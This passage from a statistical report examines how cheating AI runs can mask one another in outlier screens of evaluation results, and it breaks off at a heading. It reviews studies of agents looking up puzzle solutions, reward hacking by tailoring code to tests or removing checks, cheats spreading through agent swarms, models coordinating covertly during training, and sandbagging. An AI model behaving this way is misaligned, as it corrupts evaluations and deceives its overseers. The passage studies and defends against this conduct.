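Low overall cheating rates hide tasks on which most or all runs cheat. The problem on these tasks goes beyond masking, because when eight runs in ten cheat, even a robust screen is more likely to flag the honest runs than the cheating ones.

A partial fix can bring a task back into the range where masking occurs. In the o3 project, clarifying the instructions did not help, but a more situational instruction cut reward hacking from all ten runs to three. If those three had gained the same large amount, every single-case screen would have missed them, but a screen based on the median and MAD could have caught them.

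### Two audits of Cybench

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. Many of the puzzles have published solutions. Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating in 2025. On Cybench, 0.3% of the logs showed a success due to cheating, which they give as a lower bound. There were only four such logs, three from GPT-5 and one from o3.

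Kouremetis and colleagues found far more cheating when they tested 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. They ran each model on each task once under each of three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the severe prompt listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. Under the baseline prompt, 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

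The two headline figures have different denominators. CAISI divided successful cheating by all logs, while 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all 506 baseline transcripts, the 78 cheated passes come to 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Several other differences could explain the rest:

- The models in the later study were mostly newer, and it gave every agent dedicated web search tools. CAISI's agents reached the internet through general coding tools.
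- Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for a published solution as cheating even if it returned nothing useful. CAISI counted only cases where cheating produced the solution.
- The baseline prompt contained no rule against looking up solutions. Some of these runs may therefore not be violations in the strict sense, although their scores do not measure what the puzzle was meant to test.

Both audits used AI reviewers to read transcripts, with human checks. Neither screened scores for outliers, so the gap between them is not evidence of masking.

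The later study provides good evidence of clustering because it reports results for each task. Under the baseline prompt, the share of models that tried to cheat ranged from none on one task to 19 of 22 on another. The chi-square statistic for these counts is 144. If all tasks had the same underlying rate, it would average about 22 and rarely exceed 33.9. The same calculation across models gives 59 against a limit of 32.7, so the models also differ, but less than the tasks do.

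Under the baseline prompt, agents tried to cheat in 33% of transcripts. If one model tried to cheat on a task, the chance that another model also tried on that task was 50%. If a model tried to cheat on one task, the chance that it also tried on another task was 38%. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so these figures don't show how often a model would cheat if it repeated the same task.

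At least half of the models tried to cheat on seven of the 23 tasks, and between 14% and 32% tried on eleven others. If anomalies made up the same shares of repeated runs with graded scores, they could defeat single-case screens on all 18 tasks, but the median and MAD only on the first seven.

However, cheating runs can cluster without having unusual scores. On five tasks, every baseline pass involved cheating. The table separates these tasks from the other 18.

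| Tasks | Prompt | Passes | Share of attempts passed | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with no clean baseline pass | Baseline | 40 | 36% | 0 |
| | Standard | 22 | 21% | 6 |
| | Severe | 15 | 14% | 9 |
| Other 18 | Baseline | 170 | 43% | 132 |
| | Standard | 182 | 48% | 168 |
| | Severe | 170 | 43% | 165 |

(The standard prompt has 21 models, because one model's runs ended almost immediately and Kouremetis and colleagues excluded them.)

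On the five tasks, fewer agents passed when the prompt discouraged cheating, so cheating had probably raised scores. On the other 18, cheated passes fell from 38 under the baseline prompt to 5 under the severe prompt, but the total number of passes stayed the same. Many agents seem to have looked up answers to puzzles they could have solved. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the baseline prompt, 11 of them by cheating, and 20 under the standard prompt, none by cheating. Even without masking, a screen of total scores could not have distinguished those two results.

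Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance, so the results for individual models are less reliable than the totals.

CAISI's other results show both kinds of clustering on a smaller scale. In its internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit known software vulnerabilities, 4.8% of logs contained a successful cheat. Several models found loopholes in the same few of the benchmark's 15 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that only o4-mini passed tasks by tailoring its code to the tests or removing checks, and it did so on five of 498 tasks. The CVE-Bench result suggests faulty tasks, while the SWE-bench result suggests a habit of one model, though it rests on only five cases.

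### When agents copy one another

In the examples so far, cheating clusters because the runs share a cause. Cheating can also spread directly between agents that can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

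When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's previous submission, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a line in the teams' instructions that defined an accepted program as one that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this line and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without the line. The line is another shared cause, and it affected agents before any of them had seen another's cheat.

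Agents then copied the cheats they saw. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In experiments that controlled what the record contained, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% for a second and from 17% to 58% for a third. Detecting the cheat did not fully stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

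Cheating also spread through 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and no submission was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents issued warnings, these kept the share at 12%.

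All of this breaks the assumption of independence behind the thresholds of Grubbs's test, the generalised ESD test and the excess-spread test. If the scores have variance σ² and every pair of runs in a batch of *n* has a correlation of ρ, the expected variance within the batch and the variance of its mean are

$$E[s^2]=\sigma^2(1-\rho),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

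For a team of 16 with a correlation of 0.5, the variance within the team is half what it would be for independent runs, while the variance of the team's mean is 8.5 times as large. If nearly every member copies the same cheat, the whole team's scores shift and stay close together. An auditor who screens the members against one another sees an unusually consistent batch. Comparing the team with other teams would reveal more, unless the cheat has spread to them too.

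These results apply only where agents can see one another's work. Ordinary repeated runs happen in separate environments with no shared record, so one run can't copy another. But this separation can fail. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models, during training in 2026, passed messages and coordinated through an internal software system for over two months before OpenAI noticed.

Vaid also found evidence against a general tendency to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. When a single conversation continued to a new problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most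 experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments therefore show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it starts in ordinary evaluations.

### Are cheating rates falling?

If the newest models rarely cheat, batches with several cheating runs should become less common. The best evidence for this comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

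OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. Some recent models therefore have low rates, but an auditor can't assume that every new model will.

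Earlier evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The rate did not fall steadily across successive OpenAI models. It was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's general software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

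Rogero's review finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. The coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives agents tasks they can pass only by cheating, showed the same pattern except for Claude models. SpecBench, another benchmark, showed the opposite.

How often a model tries to cheat also depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks under the baseline prompt of Kouremetis and colleagues, four times its rate in AISI's evaluations. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 43.5% under the baseline prompt and 9.1% in AISI's evaluations. Because the same model's rate can vary this much between tests, Gray Swan's low rates can't be compared directly with the higher rates that other testers found for older models.

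Even a real fall in the average cheating rate would not show how often masking occurs. If every run had a 0.8% chance of cheating, only 1.4% of batches of 23 runs would contain two or more cheating runs. At a 4.1% chance, 24% would. These calculations assume that the risk is the same in every scenario, which the Cybench results make doubtful. An average of 4.1% over 25 scenarios could mean that about one run in 24 cheats in each scenario, or that every run cheats in one scenario and almost none do in the others.

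## Has masking been observed in real evaluation data?

No published study appears to have measured how often masking occurs in audits of AI evaluations, but it did occur in at least one real batch of runs. In the airline-delay study, three higher-scoring violations hid a rule-breaking run that would have stood out if it had been the only violation in its batch. Less direct evidence comes from researchers who planted false results in benchmark data, tested a whole group of benchmarks for inflated scores, or looked for small sets of votes that decide a ranking.

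### Violations in the airline-delay study

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) on two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). Each of the six pairings made 52 attempts with the same data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine, so each pairing is a natural batch to screen. Scoring each attempt on a million hidden flights limits the scoring error to about 0.0005, so the much larger differences between runs come from the programs the agents wrote.

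Of the ten runs that broke a data rule, five trained on a file of labelled flights that the rules reserved for measuring progress. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best compliant run scored 0.7695. The file covered the same year as the hidden flights, so the extra data may really have improved the programs. The other five calculated features from the set of flights they were making predictions for, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the set. They scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036.

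The researchers identified violations from the code, so a run's classification does not depend on its score. One automated trace checked whether the reserved labels reached a model's training, and another followed statistics calculated on the flights being scored. The researchers read the suspected violations from all their experiments and cleared seven, four of which were errors by the traces. Both traces could have missed other kinds of violation, so "compliant" means only that a run followed these two rules.

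Four of the five runs that trained on the reserved file came from one pairing, Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. If each of the five were equally likely to come from any of the six pairings, the chance of at least four coming from the same one would be 2%.

### One masked run in a batch of 52

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test for masking, but most of the Hermes and GLM-5.3 Flash batch can be reconstructed from the averages they published. The figures below are calculated from those averages and are not the study's own results. The researchers released every run's score, so anyone can check the calculations exactly.

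The batch has 47 compliant runs with a mean of 0.7379 and a standard deviation of 0.0112. The mean of all 52 runs is 0.7427, so the scores of the five violations add up to

$$52\times0.7427-47\times0.7379\approx3.939.$$

Four of the five runs trained on the reserved file. The fifth must be the run that scored 0.7116, because the same subtraction rules out every other pairing as the source of that score. For example, the only violation by pi with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash scored about 0.74. Hermes with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had three violations. If one of them had scored 0.7116, the other two would have averaged about 0.807, but no violation of that type scored above 0.8036. Subtracting 0.7116 from the five runs' total of 3.939 leaves an average of about 0.807 for the four that trained on the file.

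The lowest of these four scored 0.7855. The other three therefore average about 0.814, and none exceeds 0.8293. Whatever the exact scores of those three, the standard deviation of all 52 runs is between 0.0221 and 0.0226, twice that of the compliant runs. The four runs account for more than two-thirds of the sum of squared deviations.

The run that scored 0.7855 looks very different depending on the standard of comparison:

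| Comparison group | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of 0.7855 from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 47 compliant runs | 0.7379 | 0.011 | 4.3 |
| All 52 runs in the batch | 0.7427 | 0.022 | 1.9 |
| The other 51 runs in the batch | 0.7419 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| All 312 runs in the study | 0.7420 | 0.015 | 2.9 |

If this run had been the only violation, its z-score among the 48 remaining runs would have been 3.6, and both the three-standard-deviation rule and Grubbs's test would have flagged it. With the other violations present, its z-score is 1.9 and its leave-one-out score is 2.0, so no single-case screen flags it. Pooling all 312 runs weakens the masking because violations then make up only 3% of the batch. The run's z-score rises to 2.9, just below the usual threshold.

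The masking was only partial. The highest-scoring run in the batch has a z-score between 3.2 and 3.9, depending on the unknown scores, so the three-standard-deviation rule always flags it. The rule flags at most three of the four. In the OpenCode batch with GLM-5.3 Flash, only one run trained on the reserved file, and its score of about 0.828 has a z-score of 5.6. A similar score in the Hermes batch has a lower z-score because three other runs there made the same kind of gain.

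Removing runs one at a time appears to find all four. Each removal shrinks the standard deviation, and once the three highest runs are gone, the run that scored 0.7855 has a z-score of 3.5, above Grubbs's limit of about 3.1 for a batch of that size. The next most extreme run has a z-score of 2.2, so the procedure stops without flagging an honest run. Repeated use of Grubbs's test could fail only if the two lowest of the four scores were within about 0.001 of each other. Even then, the generalised ESD test would find all four, provided the auditor had allowed for at least four outliers.

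A screen based on the median and MAD is harder to assess without the individual scores. If the compliant scores are roughly normal, its upper limit would be about 0.785, so it would flag the three highest runs and might flag the fourth. A simple plot could have helped the auditor more, because it would show an empty gap between the best compliant run in the batch, at 0.7590, and the next run, at 0.7855. That gap is more than twice the compliant runs' standard deviation.

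If agents in two more of the 52 runs had trained on the file and all six runs had scored the same, masking would have been complete, because the three-standard-deviation rule could not have flagged any of them. Four equal anomalies among 52 runs can each have a z-score of at most 3.43, but with six the maximum falls to 2.74.

The fifth violation scored 0.7116, the lowest in the batch, so no screen for high scores would find it. A screen for low scores would probably miss it too, because it is only 2.3 standard deviations below the compliant mean. This is not masking, because the score would look unremarkable even if the other violations were removed.

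Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash shows that masking can happen in a real batch, but not how often, because it had more violations than any other pairing. Of the other five pairings, two had no violations, two had one each, and Hermes with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had three. The highest of those three scored 0.8036 and has a z-score of at least 3.5. The second highest may have been masked, but the published averages only place its score between 0.77 and 0.80.

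Masking cannot affect the researchers' simpler check because it compares a run's practice score only with that run's own hidden score. The check can still err, as it did on four runs. One reason is that it compares the agent's best experiment with the program the agent finally delivered, which may be a different version.

### False successes planted in benchmark results

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the number of false results by inserting them into existing benchmark data, whereas nobody controlled how many runs broke the rules in the airline-delay study. The data contained 18 models' answers to questions in coding, mathematics and other areas of knowledge. Each model answered each question once, so the study screened single answers rather than the total score of a run.

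Their method predicts every result from the ability of the model and the properties of the question. For pass/fail questions, the probability that model *i* passes question *q* is

$$p_{iq}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_q(\theta_i-b_q)}},$$

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability, *b<sub>q</sub>* is the question's difficulty and *a<sub>q</sub>* determines how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is a standard formula from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. If $y_{iq}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the standardised residual is approximately

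$$r_{iq}=\frac{y_{iq}-p_{iq}}{\sqrt{p_{iq}(1-p_{iq})}}.$$

A large positive residual means that a model passed a question it should have failed, which could be a sign of leaked answers.

Li and colleagues changed some of weak models' failures on hard questions to passes. They altered 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of results, with five random selections at each rate. They also altered data from open-ended questions, where a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) had scored each response. They raised the scores of responses drawn from the lowest-scoring 30% by two standard deviations.

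They then compared a detector that calculated residuals from a model fitted to the original data with one that used a model refitted to the corrupted data. The first relied on a clean reference, which an auditor may not have. The second had the same problem as a single-case screen, because the false results helped set the standard for judging them.

With the original fit, false passes were detected almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.995. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false result has a higher residual than a randomly chosen untouched one. For open-ended responses it was 0.93 to 0.98. The AUPRC, which summarises what share of flagged results are false as the auditor flags more of them, was 0.80 to 0.99 for false passes but only 0.28 to 0.83 for open-ended responses. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of altered results, which was 0.005 to 0.05. Even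 the lowest AUPRC is far better than chance, but an auditor who relied on a detector with that score would investigate many unaltered results.

The detector refitted to the corrupted data always did better than chance but was less sensitive. Li and colleagues attribute this to the refit absorbing some of the false passes. In a simplified case, suppose all 18 models have the same ability and none can really pass a particular question. If one false pass is added, the fitted probability of passing becomes 1/18 and the residual of that pass is √17, or 4.1. With two false passes the probability becomes 2/18 and each residual falls to 2.8, and with three it falls to 2.2. A cut-off of 3 would catch a single false pass but miss both if there were two. Each residual is √((1−*p*)/*p*), where *p* is the fitted probability. The same formula gives the z-score ceiling for a large batch.

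False passes by the same model can also hide one another, because each one raises the model's estimated ability and makes its other passes less surprising. A model that had the complete answer key would look like the most able model, and none of its passes would look suspicious.

Li and colleagues' experiment provides good evidence that false results can corrupt the standard of comparison in real evaluation data, but it does not measure masking separately from the effect of a single false pass. Even one false pass pulls the fit towards itself, so the refitted detector would lose some sensitivity without any masking. The researchers could have separated the two effects by planting each false pass alone, then together with others, and comparing its residuals.

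The planted errors were also unusually easy to find, because a weak model's pass on a very hard question stands out. A strong model that cheated on a moderately difficult question would have a small residual even with a perfect reference. The original data may not have been entirely clean. In the unaltered results, Li and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick had passed a specialised medical question, although it ranked last of the 18 models in that subject area. Its predicted chance of passing was 3%, and the residual was 5.4. They consider it plausible that the model had already seen the answer, but the question was multiple-choice, so it may have guessed.

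A related screen avoids refitting to the suspect data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it is being evaluated. They instructed models to behave as cautiously as possible, then checked whether each model's pattern of answers was improbable given its overall ability. The screen flagged a model if its pattern was less probable than about 90% of those in a comparison group of 171 models. It caught at least 80% of cases in which models became cautious on only some questions. A model that becomes more cautious on every question can keep a plausible pattern, so the researchers also compared the model's ability with an earlier estimate.

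The altered models could not mask one another in this experiment, because the comparison group was fixed. In practice, some models in the comparison group might also sandbag. If more than a tenth of the group did, and their patterns were the least probable, the threshold would fall among them and the screen would start to miss similar models.

### Testing a group chosen in advance

An auditor can choose a suspect group in advance and test it as a whole instead of searching for individual anomalies. Members of the group cannot hide one another by inflating the spread, because the test compares averages. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used such a test to look for benchmark gaming, such as tuning a model to do well on particular benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

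The study, by the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It used almost the same formula as DualEval, but for average scores on whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and the slope α<sub>b</sub> determines how quickly scores rise with capability. One benchmark serves as an anchor with a fixed difficulty and slope, because the scale would otherwise be arbitrary.

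Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading AI developer had ever publicly reported a result on it. They estimated every model's capability twice, once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. If developers had gamed the first group, the models should look more capable on it. The result could depend on the anchor, a benchmark included in both groups, so they repeated the comparison with different anchors.

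On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the optimised-for benchmarks. The most capable models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of their progress. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and measured the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant evidence of gaming.

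This null result is weak evidence about whether individual models gamed individual benchmarks. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. An average difference of 0.12 could also come from a small gain by every model or a gain of 1.2 units by one model in ten. The researchers also excluded models heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many specialised agents built for SWE-bench Verified. This made their capability estimates more representative but removed some of the most likely cases of gaming.

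Another limitation of the formula is that the test can detect gaming mainly when some models benefit more than others. If gaming raises every model's performance on a benchmark by the same number of capability units, the fit can account for the higher scores by lowering the benchmark's estimated difficulty by the same amount, leaving the estimated capabilities almost unchanged. The shared error again becomes part of the standard of comparison, even though the auditor chose the group in advance.

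Even a significant difference could have come from a model's specialisation in certain tasks rather than from gaming. Both can produce the same residuals, because the formula gives each model only one capability value. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising locations from images. They interpret this as weak evidence that Anthropic focused more on coding than on images.

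### Influential votes on leaderboards

Perhaps the closest research to a direct study of masking in AI evaluation concerns votes instead of repeated runs. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change which model ranked first.

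Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed all the votes with the largest effects and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but they acknowledge that the method can miss other sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

Masking is one way the method could miss a small group of votes that determines a ranking. The selection step adds up the separate effects of individual votes, a shortcut that missed influential groups in the regression tests described earlier. The researchers' main experiments do not measure how often this happens with votes. An auditor therefore can't rule out that a small group of votes determines a ranking, even if the method finds the ranking stable.

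## How often do robust screens flag honest runs?

In a batch of ten honest runs with normally distributed scores, a screen based on the median and MAD flags at least one run about 9% of the time at the usual cutoff of 3.5. In a batch of three, it does so 29% of the time. Unlike swamping, these false alarms can occur without an anomalous run in the batch. They matter because auditors will often have only a few repeats to work with, as Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most researchers run an agent only once per task.

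### Small batches

If the auditor knew the true centre and standard deviation, only about one honest score in 2,150 would lie more than 3.5 standard deviations away. In practice the auditor estimates both from the same few runs, and the MAD is often much too small. Park, Kim and Wang simulated ten million normal samples of each size up to 100 in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019). On average, the scaled MAD was 33% too small with three values, 18% with five and 9% with ten. It also varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation equal to 37% of its average for samples of ten.

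For three runs, the false-alarm rate has an exact formula. Let *a* be the smaller gap between neighbouring scores and *b* the larger. The distances from the middle score are 0, *a* and *b*, so the unscaled MAD is *a*, and the screen flags the most distant run when *b*/*a* exceeds 3.5 × 1.4826, or 5.19. For three independent normal scores,

$$P\!\left(\frac{b}{a}>r\right)=\frac{6}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt3}{2r+1}\right),$$

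which gives 28.9%. The table compares this with larger batches. The figure for five runs comes from numerical integration. Those for 10, 20 and 40 runs are interpolated from simulations by Iglewicz and Hoaglin. Their manual describes its rates as shares of observations, but the numbers only make sense as shares of batches.

| Honest runs in the batch | Chance of at least one flag at 3.5 | Chance if centre and spread were known | Cutoff for a 5% chance |
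|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0.1% | 22 |
| 5 | About 20% | 0.2% | 7 to 8 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.5% | 4.19 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.9% | 3.78 |
| 40 | 6% | 1.8% | 3.60 |

Park and colleagues provide factors that correct the MAD's average error. The correction helps only a little because it does not make the MAD less variable. It lowers the false-alarm rate from 29% to 20% with three runs and from 9% to about 7% with ten. According to *Finite-sample Rousseeuw-Croux scale estimators*, more precise scales such as S<sub>n</sub> and Q<sub>n</sub> also lose some of their advantage in small samples. Even the ordinary standard deviation is uncertain by about half when estimated from three runs.

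The more general remedy is to calibrate the cutoff by simulation:

1. Simulate many batches of honest runs, with the same number of runs and the same scoring scale as the real batch.
2. Apply the complete screen to each simulated batch and record its largest robust z-score.
3. Use the value that only 5% of the simulated batches exceed as the cutoff.

Simulating 10,000 batches gives a false-alarm rate accurate to within about half a percentage point, provided honest scores follow the simulated distribution.

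Calibration matters even more after a regression adjustment. Salini and colleagues simulated clean datasets and applied tests that should have flagged an outlier in only 1% of them. With 50 points and ten coefficients, least squares stayed close to that rate, but MM-estimation and the version of least trimmed squares with a 50% breakdown point flagged at least one point in nearly every dataset. The main cause was again an estimated spread that was too small. Of the robust methods, only the forward search had a rate close to that of least squares in every setting. Salini and colleagues then used simulation to correct the thresholds, which often reduced the power to detect real outliers only slightly.

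An auditor can also take the spread from a source outside the batch. ISO (2015), the international standards body, describes this approach for proficiency tests, in which many laboratories measure the same material. The organisers can fix a standard deviation in advance, and a result three or more standard deviations from the accepted value calls for action. An auditor could similarly use earlier batches of the same agent on the same evaluation. Twenty batches of five runs would together give a standard deviation uncertain by only about 8%, although undetected anomalies in those batches would inflate the estimate.

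### When most runs have the same score

Suppose six of ten runs score 27 on a 30-question test. The median is then 27, and six of the ten distances from it are zero, so the MAD is also zero. A run that scores 26 or 28 is infinitely many MADs from the median.

A screen based on the MAD can easily flag runs when no agent has cheated. Suppose an agent always passes 25 of 30 questions, always fails two, and passes each of the other three with probability 2/3. Its average score is 27. In about 31% of batches of ten runs, at least six runs have the same score, so the MAD is zero. Nearly all of those batches contain an honest run with a different score, which the screen flags. Real evaluations can have a similar pattern. Half of the *AgentLens* test points never varied, and the pass/fail check accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score.

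Some software, such as hyperfine, a tool for timing computer programs, replaces a zero MAD with a tiny positive number. This prevents division by zero, but any score that differs from the median still gets an enormous z-score. The problem is less serious for precise timings, which are rarely identical, than for counts of correct answers.

A better repair is to set a minimum for the scale, but the choice of minimum matters:

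- **One question.** The screen ignores any difference of three questions or less. In the example, it couldn't flag even a perfect score of 30.
- **The chance spread of the questions.** The agent's pass rates on the individual questions imply a standard deviation of 0.82 questions. With this as the minimum, a score of 30 is 3.7 units above the median and the screen flags it. Scores from 25 to 28, the only ones the honest agent can get, pass.
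- **The binomial ceiling.** If only the average pass rate is known, the largest possible chance spread is 1.64 questions. This is safe against false alarms but again misses a score of 30.

The second option is best if the auditor has the result for each question. Another option when the MAD is zero is the mean absolute deviation, which is zero only if every run has the same score. However, a single extreme run can inflate it, so masking may return.

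### Honest scores with two peaks or a long tail

An agent's results on the same task can vary widely between runs, even under identical conditions. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office work across several web applications, which they reset before each run. On one expense task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 in three runs, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. They attribute differences like these to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. An agent that uses 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough steps left to recover.

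The median and MAD screen would flag a run in each set. Gemini's MAD is zero, so its best run has an infinite robust z-score. Qwen's worst run has a robust z-score of −4.0. Shi and colleagues report no cheating in either case.

Robust screens still flag honest runs in larger batches. Suppose an agent finds a valid strategy in 30% of its runs and scores about 70 when it does and about 10 otherwise. In a batch of ten, the robust screen flags every run in the smaller group unless the groups are equal or one is empty, so it flags honest runs in 87% of batches. Grubbs's test flags fewer because honest runs in the same group mask one another, just as cheating runs do. It flags a run only if that run is alone in its group, which happens in 12% of batches.

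ISO recommends plotting a histogram to check for two peaks. If there are two, an auditor could read a few transcripts from each group, because the scores cannot show whether the runs in the smaller group found a good strategy or a leaked answer.

A long tail causes similar errors. *Input data quality control for NDNQI national comparative statistics and quarterly reports*, a study of methods for checking US nursing data, compared three robust screens on simulated data. Each dataset had 990 ordinary values and 10 planted outliers, and all three screens found every outlier. The MAD screen also flagged 2.9% of the ordinary values when the data were mildly skewed (skewness of 1) and 12.3% when they were strongly skewed (skewness of 3). A screen based on the interquartile range flagged 2.8% and 8.1%, respectively.

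If the score is a ratio, such as how many times faster a program became, taking logarithms may make the distribution more symmetrical. Another option is a limit that holds for any distribution. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) uses the inequality

$$P\!\left(Y\ge\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1\alpha-1}\right)\le\alpha,$$

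where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *Y*. For a false-alarm rate of 1% per value, the limit is almost ten standard deviations above the mean. This protection brings masking back if μ and σ come from the batch. The square root is the same as the z-score ceiling for a group that makes up a share α of a large batch, so a group of that size can never exceed the limit, whether its members are honest or not.

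### Screening many batches

An audit of 20 models on 25 tasks produces 500 batches. If each batch contains ten honest runs with normal scores, a cutoff of 3.5 will wrongly flag at least one run in about 46 batches. A cutoff calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate per batch reduces this to about 25, but at least one false alarm somewhere in the audit is still practically certain.

The strictest remedy is to limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit. The Bonferroni method divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of batches, so a 5% rate for the audit becomes 0.01% for each of the 500 batches. This can make the screen useless for small batches. With three runs, the formula above gives a cutoff of about 11,000, whereas 4.15 would be enough if the auditor knew the true centre and spread.

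The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged batches that are honest. The usual method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, starts with a p-value for each batch, which is the chance that an honest batch would look at least as extreme. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,q}{m},$$

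where *q* is the accepted false discovery rate. The auditor then flags the first *i* batches. If the batches are independent, the false discovery rate is at most *q*.

Suppose 20 of the 500 batches contain anomalous runs, with p-values between 0.0002 and 0.001. The expected results are:

| Rule | Anomalous batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 3.5 | 20 | 44 |
| Calibrated cutoff, 5% per batch | 20 | 24 |
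| False discovery rate of 10% | 20 | 2 |
| 5% chance of any false alarm | 0 | 0.05 |

Controlling the false discovery rate works well here because the anomalies are strong and fairly numerous. Their small p-values raise the threshold for the remaining batches to about 0.0044. With only one anomalous batch, the threshold would usually be close to 0.0002, and the method would have little advantage over Bonferroni.

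Both methods need accurate p-values far into the tail. An auditor who calculates them by simulation needs many more than 10,000 simulated batches to estimate a p-value of 0.0001. If the scores can be put on a common scale, the auditor could instead pool them and estimate the distribution of honest scores from the whole audit. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (2019) uses the median and MAD to estimate the centre and spread of such a distribution. With thousands of runs, these estimates are much less noisy than those from a single batch, but pooling assumes that the distribution of honest scores has a similar shape on every task.

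### The cost of a false alarm

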